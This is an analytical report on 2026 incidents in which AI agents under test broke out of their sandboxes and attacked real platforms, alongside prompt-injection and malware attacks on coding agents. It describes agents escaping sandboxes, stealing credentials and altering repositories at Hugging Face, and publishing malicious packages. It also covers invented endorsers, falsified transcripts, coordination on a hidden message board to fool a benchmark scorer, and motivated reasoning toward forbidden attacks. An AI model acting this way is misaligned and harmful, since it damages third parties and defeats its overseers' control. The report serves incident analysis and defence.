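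The most awkward problem was a mix-up of instructions. SC Media reports that some agents on the harder range received the prompt for the easier one, which ruled out the intended point of entry. Gooding says this happened in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, so those agents had a task with no permitted solution. The mix-up can't be the whole explanation, because other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. According to DHInsights, AISI hasn't been able to confirm that it made the behaviour worse.

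Chaos Labs notes that AISI's prompt listed which networks were in scope but didn't limit what the agents could do on the public internet or forbid them to manipulate people. AISI explains that such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models whose developers had trained them to behave well. AISI also had no system that could check an action before an agent carried it out. The Hacker News reports that a plan to restrict which sites the agents could reach had been delayed since April because work on harder ranges took priority.

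Willison and Chaos Labs attribute most of what happened to the setup. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and disabled filters attacked real targets. The setup explains well how the agent reached GitHub, but it explains less well why the agent then invented a German engineer to vouch for its malware. A person hired to break into a simulated network wouldn't need a rule against doing that.

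### Did the model know the people were real?

In August, AISI had mixed evidence and couldn't tell whether the agent knew the two developers were real people. The agent had rejected one attack on PyPI because it might do real harm. The Hacker News reports that, a few messages before opening the pull request, the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". It could still have believed that the developers were characters in the exercise, and iTnews thinks it did.

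AISI had only summaries of the model's reasoning. The agent was also working from summaries, because on a long task the model periodically condenses its earlier work and continues from the short version. Pignati explains that this process can replace a suspicion that someone is real with a firm statement that they are simulated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later used this mechanism to test the model in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They worked for AISI and had access to the model's full reasoning. They took the agent's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and inserted statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 steps, with a simulator providing the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model what it thought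 of the attack.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 added statements, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

This makes it hard to blame the attack on a mistaken belief alone. Mythos 5 could work out from the evidence that the target was real, and said so when asked, but it still attacked while working on the task. An explicit prohibition stopped it most of the time, which suggests that AISI's failure to state the rules mattered a good deal. Three attacks in 25 is still a bad result after such a clear instruction. The researchers acknowledge that operators would normally put a prohibition in the original instructions, where a model might give it more weight than in a summary.

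Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the repository contained a CLAUDE.md file for Claude Code, which a human developer who uses Claude would also have. The researchers identified 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model continue, and they call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had little information about the training and call their evidence indirect.

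The Decoder reports a similar idea from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. He suggests that a model may learn separate habits for different kinds of work, so that in a hacking exercise it would pursue the goal single-mindedly, without the caution it learned elsewhere. This would fit the difference between Mythos 5's answers and its actions, though nobody has tested the idea on this model.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios, each starting after several failed attempts at a hacking exercise, and measured how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

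| Developer | Model | Share of samples with an attempt to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low figures for newer Anthropic models (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) may reflect better behaviour or just better recognition of tests. These models often raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of samples. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that its tools were returning made-up results.

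AISI and Anthropic shared findings during their investigations, and both have an interest in how the incident looks. An outside review should come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. AISI announced in August that it intended to work with METR, and was sharing the transcripts with it when Järviniemi and colleagues wrote their report.

### Kai Gritun and the farming of reputation

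The Mythos 5 agent came to myNetwork with a new account and no history. A patient attacker would first build a record of useful work, as Jia Tan did before planting the XZ Utils backdoor. People call this reputation farming when the contributions serve mainly to make the contributor look trustworthy.

In February 2026 Socket described an account that seemed to be doing this quickly. Its owner claimed to be a developer named Kai Gritun, but Socket concluded that an autonomous AI agent was running the account. According to Plushcap's summary of Socket's article, the account opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks of its creation. Maintainers accepted several, including some in widely used projects such as the build tool Nx. The GitHub profile didn't disclose that an AI ran the account. The agent also wrote to maintainers directly, citing its accepted work as a credential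 and offering paid services.

Socket compared this to the long preparation of the XZ attack. The comparison is reasonable as a warning, but none of Kai Gritun's contributions is known to contain malicious code. The paid services suggest a simpler motive, which is to attract consulting work with accepted pull requests to famous projects. Jia Tan also worked differently, concentrating on one project until its maintainer depended on him. Kai Gritun averaged about one pull request per repository, which builds an impressive profile but gives no single maintainer much reason to hand over control.

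The lack of disclosure is a problem whatever the motive, because maintainers who accepted the patches may have thought they were getting to know a person who would answer for the code later.

### MJ Rathbun and the pressure on reviewers

In the other February case, an agent retaliated publicly after a maintainer rejected its code. An account named crabby-rathbun, whose agent called itself MJ Rathbun, sent a pull request to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Moth reports in *An AI Agent Got Its Code Rejected* that the agent proposed a small change to three files and claimed a 36% speed improvement in narrow tests. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the pull request within 40 minutes because matplotlib requires contributors to show that a human understands the code. Within hours, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping.

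Sources disagree on how much of this the agent did by itself. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) says only that an agent "allegedly" wrote the attack. The Decoder, which calls the episode a smear campaign, says a human was at least partly behind it. Nobody is known to have found malicious code in the rejected change.

It belongs with the AISI case because it put pressure on a reviewer. A maintainer who expects a public attack after every refusal may start to accept code they would rather reject. Refusing is also tiring when the other side has unlimited time. James Ranson, who maintains the Trickster project, told Axios that he and others like him were "just praying" not to become the next target. Axios found that poor AI-written contributions were mostly going to the largest projects, which have more people to deal with them. Maintainers of smaller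 projects fear what will happen when these contributions reach them in large numbers.

### Can an agent earn trust in days instead of years?

The cases of Jia Tan and Kai Gritun don't show that agents have cut the time needed to earn a project's trust from years to days. Jia Tan's operation took more than two years and Kai Gritun had code in major projects within two weeks, but the two contributors obtained different things.

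A stranger with a useful fix could always hope to see it merged within days, and Kai Gritun is known only to have had patches merged. The right to merge changes is much harder to obtain. Jia Tan needed about 14 months from his first patch to get it, and Plushcap mentions no project that gave Kai Gritun anything similar.

The Mythos 5 agent is a more direct test because it tried to get malicious code accepted with no reputation. It used a real bug fix and a fake endorsement, and it failed. One failure proves little, particularly since the attack might have gone further if Demir hadn't turned up, but it doesn't support the idea that an agent can manufacture enough trust in a day and a half.

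An agent can write patches faster than a person, but it can't speed up a maintainer's decision to share control. A burst of contributions may delay that decision if projects respond as matplotlib did, by asking for proof that a human understands the code.

An agent can reduce the work of running a fake contributor. Jia Tan's operators spent years on one target, while Kai Gritun's agent opened pull requests in 95 repositories in two weeks. An attacker with similar tools could run plausible fake contributors in many projects at once, wait as long as Jia Tan did, and use whichever account a maintainer eventually trusted.

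## Agents under test that reached package registries and code platforms

The Mythos 5 agent that attacked myNetwork had gone outside its test to pass it. Other agents in training or testing at OpenAI and Anthropic also acted on real open-source platforms in 2026, and some got much further. They published packages on public registries, broke into Hugging Face and opened a pull request against their instructions. No outside attacker directed them, so the companies that ran them hold most of the evidence about their behaviour.

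### RubyGems, May and June

On May 12, 2026, Maciej Mensfeld, a product manager at the security company Mend.io, disclosed that someone was flooding RubyGems with junk packages. The registry's maintainers suspended new sign-ups for about four days. Socket, the security company that had described the Kai Gritun account in February, found a cluster of more than 150 packages carrying data from British local council websites. The purpose was unclear, since those websites are public.

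In September the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx attributed the flood to OpenAI agents. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) explains their theory that the agents, probably on information-gathering tasks, exploited RubyDoc.info, a site that builds documentation for Ruby packages. While building the documentation, the site could run a script supplied by the package's author. An agent could therefore publish a package and have the site's server do things that the agent's own environment didn't allow.

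The package counts differ because they cover different things. Mensfeld spoke of hundreds, and the researchers also gave "hundreds" for May 11 in their short statement. Their full tally lists one package on May 5, more than 2,000 on May 11 and 12, five on May 26 and 27, and 83 on June 18. Socket's figure of 150 covers only the cluster it had analysed.

Some of the evidence for the attribution to OpenAI is weak. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, 15 listed "oai" as the author, and one gave a contact address beginning with "openai". Anyone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have added those details. A language model apparently wrote the packages, but that doesn't identify the company responsible.

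The overlap with an earlier case is more persuasive. The same researchers had found agents using DseWiki, a German wiki, to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. The agents that published packages in June requested 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May agents requested different files, though of a similar kind and with similar methods, so the overlap is stronger evidence for the 83 packages in June than for the May flood that closed sign-ups.

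OpenAI then largely settled whose agents they were. The News International's *OpenAI agents uploaded ‘hundreds of malicious packages’ during testing* (2026) reports that the company told the Wall Street Journal its agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks" and retrieve public information. That statement doesn't confirm the number of packages or the use of RubyDoc's servers. Kovacs's *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (2026) reported on September 15 that the company was investigating.

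OpenAI calls the tasks benign and the researchers call the packages malicious. Both descriptions may be right, because looking up council data is harmless in itself and the harm lies in filling a public registry with junk to do it.

The episode also casts doubt on how well OpenAI knew what its agents had been doing. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, published on August 26, dates the earliest confirmed file that its agents wrote to an external platform to May 26. If the researchers' dates are right, the agents had published more than 2,000 packages two weeks earlier. Either OpenAI hadn't yet found the uploads or it had left them out as unrelated.

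### Mythos 5's package on PyPI

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

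This is the clearest supply-chain attack of the four episodes, because an agent put malware on a public registry and computers ran it. Anyone with a valid account can publish on PyPI, and a new package has no maintainer who might object, so the attack didn't require PyPI to malfunction. The number of victims depends mostly on who installs the package, so the 15 systems in this episode are a poor guide to how far a similar package could spread.

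The figures come from Anthropic, which ran the evaluations. Anthropic has little reason to invent victims of its own model, but it can count only the affected systems it knows about.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets in repositories that work much like GitHub's. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems while being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. In each of the benchmark's 898 tasks, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to produce a working attack on it. To prove the attack works, the agent retrieves a "flag", a secret string protected by the target.

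OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. Like AISI, it had switched off the usual cyber classifiers. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. It could install packages only through Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI that fetches and stores copies of public packages.

Artifactory was the weak point. In May, agents in training discovered that they could leave each other notes there. The first note was a request for a missing data file. On June 26, agents working on the ExploitGym benchmark gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and staff traced the activity to the benchmark, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. On July 4 the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter access and resumed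 its cyber tests on July 7, although the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

By July 8 the agents had a new message board running, this time using folder names on the server. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied it at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the board.

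On July 8, agents also found a way from Artifactory to the public internet. Two days later, one of them found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. On July 11, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return some of their own secrets when processing it. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined in.

OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They also took credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories and the company's internal messaging service, and downloaded four private repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several server clusters in less than 13 hours.

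Besides Hugging Face, the agents affected customers of two other companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they took over a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet, and launched attacks from it. They also used leaked credentials to get into a customer account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and stored attack files and stolen credentials there.

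From that account they carried out two supply-chain attacks on OpenAI itself. Both involved Artifactory, the server OpenAI used to keep its agents away from public registries. In the first, they got Artifactory to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no sign that any other test loaded it. In the second, on July 13, they used a malicious Ruby package to run code on Artifactory and steal the key that signs its administrator tokens.

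### Whether the agents altered hosted repositories

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site). The company also verified that its published packages and container images were clean. According to Axios, the company later said the only customer assets the attackers had accessed were benchmark solutions in five datasets.

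According to OpenAI's report, agents also altered one of Hugging Face's own private repositories. On July 13 they used a stolen key to change its source code, opened a draft pull request and triggered the repository's build workflow, which ran code that sent a signal over the network. The change never reached the main code or a release. In a short summary of the joint investigation, Greenblatt (2026) cites a malicious pull request with a misleading description as typical of the most serious attempts to deceive humans that the team found.

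The agents also wrote to public parts of the site. One created a repository with a user's leaked credentials, and others used public datasets to store stolen data and send commands to the workers they controlled. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, describes two public repositories where the agents left their tools and stolen files. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of the 547 objects in them.

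The agents altered hosted repositories, including private source code, but Hugging Face found no changes to the public models and packages that its users rely on. This was still a compromise, because the agents changed code without authorisation and stole secrets.

### What ended the break-in, and how good the evidence is

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and cut off the agents' access on July 13. Activity had already fallen on July 12, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the break-in until July 20, after an alert the day before that had seemed unrelated.

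The main facts are well established because OpenAI and Hugging Face each found them in their own investigations. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files. Hugging Face also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the storage account the agents had borrowed.

The three outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events between July 7 and 13. They couldn't query the research model that did most of the hacking, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. At least 96 of those transcripts contained command results that agents had falsified. The falsifications found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones.

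OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the investigators' report. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader argued that nobody should call the investigation independent on those terms, and another compared it to a cover-up. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. A bigger problem is that their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked, so OpenAI is the main source on these parts of its own failure.

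### A pull request that should have gone to Slack

The fourth episode involves an OpenAI model built for long tasks. According to the Substack newsletter kenhuangus, the agent had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for its benchmark, which was based on the small language model NanoGPT, asked for a GitHub pull request. The agent spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then opened a public pull request.

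This account is secondhand and less well established than the Hugging Face break-in. Opening a pull request doesn't compromise a repository, and the more obvious risk was to OpenAI, since an agent that publishes its work may reveal something its operator wanted to keep private.

The agent had two conflicting instructions and followed the one its operator had overruled. It wasn't trying to cheat, but it treated the sandbox as an obstacle to delivering the work. The same could happen to a developer whose agent reads a project's contribution guide and gives the guide priority over a request to keep a change private.

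### What the episodes have in common

| Episode | Assigned task | Route to the outside | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | Retrieving public information | Package registry and documentation site | More than 2,000 junk packages, sign-ups suspended for about four days |
| PyPI | Cybersecurity evaluation | Misconfigured evaluation | Malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| Hugging Face | Attacking programs with known weaknesses | Flaws in the internal package server | Stolen credentials and private code, one private repository altered |
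| NanoGPT pull request | Running a benchmark | Hole in the sandbox | Unauthorised public pull request |

OpenAI puts much of the blame for the Hugging Face attack on agents persisting at tasks that may have no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to start probing its sandbox and find the board.

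Training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to set the update time of a post on a test website to a particular value, but the site had no setting for it. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full system privileges, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time directly and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning of agents from one of the research model's training runs and found that out-of-bounds probing had become more common as the run progressed.

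Agents also did this outside hacking exercises. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach, so it tried to break into Artifactory to get internet access. The RubyGems agents seem to have been in a similar position, with an ordinary lookup task and a restricted connection. AISI's mix-up of prompts also left some agents with no permitted solution. To avoid such incidents, operators should check that an agent can do the task with the access provided, and give it a way to report that it can't.

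An impossible task explains why an agent looks for another route, but not why it chooses to attack somebody. One possible reason is that it mistakes real targets for part of the test. The agent in AISI's July incident had convinced itself that two real developers belonged to its exercise. Similarly, if an evaluation is accidentally connected to the internet, an agent told to attack a simulated company may not notice that the company is real. That may be part of what happened in Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

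That explanation doesn't account for the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined because they thought it would help the group, so clearer labels on real systems wouldn't have deterred them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% soon took part. One agent declined, reasoning that this was malicious activity it should avoid.

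The agents said they were interested in the program that would score them. In the message board's first hours, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they could have submitted the right answers. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to examine their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. Hundreds of agents broke into a company largely to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include.

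Hugging Face had interpreted the motive differently. Its technical timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat by obtaining the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI's report also describes a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence because they could read the agents' reasoning. Many of those agents had already decided that their task was impossible, so an answer key would have been of little use to them. Some did look for specific solutions, but securing them would have removed only part of the motive.

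The agents shared their discoveries, so when one found credentials or a weakness in Hugging Face's servers, the rest could use them within hours. The designated successor to the agent that had founded the board sent hundreds of work assignments to other agents. It also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to sacrifice their runs in experiments for the group. OpenAI traces this behaviour to training in which models learned to work together through an approved tool. Wijk and colleagues are unsure how much the teamwork helped, because the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer and may have distracted each other.

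The agents needed a network connection to reach outsiders. AISI had left its agents' internet access open, while OpenAI's ExploitGym sandbox blocked direct access but allowed package downloads. Coding agents are hard to use without packages, so operators tend to allow these downloads even when they block other access. The Hugging Face and RubyGems episodes show that agents can also use this channel to send requests out. Operators should treat a package server as a connection to the outside, even if it is inside their own network.

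This list is probably incomplete. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to keep systematic records and have independent researchers examine the most serious cases. Without such records, outsiders can't tell whether these episodes are rare or often go unnoticed.

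### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

On September 28, AISI published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, tested with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, so no real project was at risk.

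Astra completed attacks at more than four times Sol's rate. The gap may partly reflect capability rather than willingness, because a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. The rate of attempts would better measure willingness, but the rate of completed attacks matters more to potential victims.

The 29.2% figure applies to AISI's scenario and to a model without the filters that its public customers get. It isn't the chance that a developer who asks Astra to fix a bug will set off an attack. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the setup matters a great deal. In preliminary tests on ExploitGym, models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards on a different task, so dividing AISI's figure by a hundred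 wouldn't give the risk of ordinary use.

The simulation may also have affected the rate. In Järviniemi and colleagues' tests, Astra usually stated that its tools were returning made-up results, and that suspicion could make a model attack more freely or behave better.

A much lower rate could still be a problem for open-source projects. If one run in a thousand led to an unrequested attack, an operator that launched 20,000 agents should expect about 20 attacks, and a single malicious package can reach many users. Companies that train and test models run agents at this scale, often with reduced safeguards. The results give them good reason to block access to public registries during such tests, even when the task is unrelated to software supply chains.

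## Coding agents misled by the text they read

An outsider can cause a coding agent to do harm during ordinary work, such as sorting bug reports or setting up a project, by changing something the agent reads. This differs from the attacks on RubyGems and Hugging Face, in which no outsider steered the agents.

Besides pull requests, prompt injections can appear in bug reports, a project's README file (its introductory document) or the error message from the last command. Developers can't have the agent ignore all instructions in these texts, because an agent that sets up a project has to follow the setup guide. If the agent wrongly follows an instruction, the computer runs the resulting command as if the user had typed it.

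The wording of an attack strongly affects whether it succeeds. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which openly worded attacks never succeeded against well-defended coding agents. The same payload got through in 11.6 to 33.5% of attempts when the researchers hid it in documentation that the agents reused. This may be why hackerbot-claw's crude instructions to a Claude reviewer failed in February 2026, while a blander message had probably worked on the Cline project's Claude-based agent a month earlier.

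### How a bug report could reach Cline's releases

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that developers use as a code editor extension or as a command-line program, Cline CLI, installed from npm. On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Claude whenever someone opened an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request. Claude was supposed to analyse the issue and write a first response. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), the configuration let any GitHub user start the workflow and let Claude run shell commands.

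The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness within days and later described it in *Clinejection* (2026). The workflow copied the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. Khan wrote a title that resembled a tool's error message and included a request to install a helper package before continuing with the issue. npm packages can run a script during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect the script first. Khan tested this on a separate copy of Cline's repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt.

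That alone wouldn't have given an attacker much. The maintainers had limited the triage workflow's GitHub token to reading code and writing to issues, and the only other secret within direct reach was a key for Anthropic's models. But the workflow shared a cache (files that GitHub stores to speed up later runs) with a nightly workflow that published a test version of Cline and held the tokens for publishing Cline itself. GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite cached files, but Khan knew a way around this. An attacker who controlled the triage workflow could therefore plant altered files, which the nightly workflow would load and run.

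Separate tokens for nightly test versions wouldn't have limited the damage. Editor marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, and npm ties it to a package. Cline used the same publisher and package for test and official versions, so anyone who stole the nightly tokens could release an official version.

### From the first warning to the unauthorised release

Khan reported the weakness on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on January 8, January 18 and February 7, received only a ticket number, and published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

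By then someone else had found it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and recovered a deleted issue from January 28. An account called glthub-actions, with an L in place of the first I in "github-actions", had opened it with a title modelled on Khan's. The issue was open for about five minutes, and its title then changed to "user error". The attacker probably learned the method from Khan's test copy, which had been publicly visible. Between January 31 and February 3, several of Cline's nightly runs failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of his cache-poisoning tool, which anyone can download.

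On February 10, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline assured him the next day that it had replaced every publishing token. In fact, staff had deleted the wrong npm token. Rizwan explains that the management page they used to check their work showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

At 11:26 UTC on February 17, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline CLI. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and a script that also installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token.

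A newer npm feature, trusted publishing, ties each release to a particular build workflow and should have made such a token unnecessary. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, an analysis for StepSecurity (Likhith, 2026), found that earlier releases of Cline CLI had used it. But npm still accepted the old token, so anyone who had stolen it could still publish a release. Henrik Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs quoted by The Hacker News (2026), recommends that maintainers also disable publishing with traditional tokens. Cline has since done this.

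### What is proven about the Cline attack

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger could make the triage agent run code | Khan's tests on a copy, and Cline's confirmation | Established |
| Someone tried this on the real repository | The issue of January 28 that Bargury recovered | Established |
| Claude followed the instructions in that issue | Khan's success with a similar title, and later signs of tampering | Probable |
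| The attacker altered the shared cache | The failed nightly runs | Probable |
| The attacker took the npm token from the nightly workflow | The anonymous email, and the later use of the token | Probable |
| Someone published version 2.3.0 with the token | npm's release data and Cline's post-mortem | Established |

Press coverage often presents the whole chain as fact. The Hacker News describes Khan's attack route and adds that "this is exactly what happened". Khan and Rizwan, who are closer to the evidence, are more careful. Khan wrote before the release that it was unclear whether the attacker had come in through the triage workflow, though he called it "the most obvious path". He later only presumed that the same person had published version 2.3.0. Rizwan describes the route as something an attacker could have done.

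Bargury goes furthest, concluding with high confidence that glthub-actions was responsible for everything from the issue to the release. The evidence for attributing the issue is good, but the release came 20 days later, and a stolen token can pass to someone else in that time. Bargury's report is also inconsistent about the script that the issue would have led Claude to run. Bargury describes it as lost in the main text but marks it as recovered in the list of technical evidence.

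The attacker may have been looking for bugs to report. A day before the Cline issue, the same account had attacked a New Relic repository that, according to Bargury, existed for such tests. The attacker also installed a legitimate program instead of malware, which suggests a demonstration. But Cline had not agreed to a demonstration on its users. Khan denies any part in the attack and says, in a statement in the AI Incident Database, that he tested only on his own copy.

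The number of victims is uncertain too. Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads of the altered version. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a blog post from grith.ai, equates downloads with machines in its headline. One machine can download a package several times, and build servers often do, so the number of affected developers was probably lower. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, which suggests the script worked on at least some machines.

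Those developers probably came to little harm. Likhith calls OpenClaw a persistent backdoor because it normally runs a background service that can execute commands. Plate points out that the script installed OpenClaw without starting this service. He rates the impact as low, and Cline agrees. The attacker could have done far more damage with the same token.

If the probable steps are right, this was a hijacking. Cline says its source repository wasn't compromised because the triage workflow couldn't push code. Under the definition used here, the theft of the token and the unauthorised release were still compromises. Cline had trusted issue titles as material for Claude to analyse, and had relied on a restricted token to limit what Claude did with them. Rizwan now compares this setup to giving every GitHub user access to a shell.

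### Malware that starts the developer's own agent

In two attacks from the summer of 2025, the attackers first got their code into a released product and then tried to use AI agents on the victims' machines. The malicious code started the agent and supplied the prompt, so there was no legitimate task to hijack.

The first attack targeted Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that someone had added a prompt to the assistant's extension for the VS Code editor, instructing an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater".

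Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the attack through GitHub's public records. On July 13, the account lkmanka58 added the prompt to the extension's repository. Twenty minutes later, it changed the packaging script to include the prompt only in production builds, where tests wouldn't reveal it. Amazon released the result as version 1.84.0 on July 17. When a developer opened the extension, it was supposed to start Q's command-line agent with every tool pre-approved and without asking the user any questions.

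The attack failed because of a syntax error in the planted code, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), which says that no customer's systems were changed. NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, also says that a syntax error kept the extension from reaching the agent. Amazon released a clean version about 31 hours after the bad one. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) mentions more than 964,000 installations, but this is the extension's total since its launch, not the number of people who received version 1.84.0.

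It is less clear how the hacker got in. The hacker claimed to have submitted a pull request and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". SC Media dates the pull request to July 13. Zenity Labs, working from a version of the claim that placed it in late June, found no activity by the hacker's account in the repository that month. AWS says that a GitHub token in its build configuration had excessive rights, which let the hacker commit code that an automated process then released. The hacker's claim and AWS's explanation could both be true if the pull request exposed the token. In either case, the token and the release process were at fault, and the hacker didn't have to deceive an AI system to get the prompt into the product.

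A month later, attackers did something similar with Nx, a widely used build tool, and this time their malware ran. An attacker exploited a flaw in one of Nx's GitHub workflows, stole an npm token and used it to publish malicious versions, according to the official advisory cited in Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. The security company Snyk reports that the commit that sent the token to the attacker was made on August 24. Kurmi (2025), writing for StepSecurity, reports that the malicious versions began to appear at about 22:32 UTC on August 26 and were available for just over five hours.

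The malware ran as soon as a developer installed one of these versions. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that the malware searched the computer for secrets and checked for the command-line agents of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it prompted the agent to look for sensitive files. The prompts varied between packages. Socket's researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), found that one targeted cryptocurrency keys and other secrets in particular directories, while another told the agent to collect any interesting text file. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025), the malware then posted the stolen credentials in a new repository under the victim's own GitHub account.

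An agent is useful to a thief because it can judge whether an unfamiliar file looks valuable, while a conventional script needs a list of names or patterns to look for. The developer has also already installed the agent, and security software may treat it as normal for the agent to read many files. The model may refuse to help, but the Nx malware could find SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) and npm tokens without an AI.

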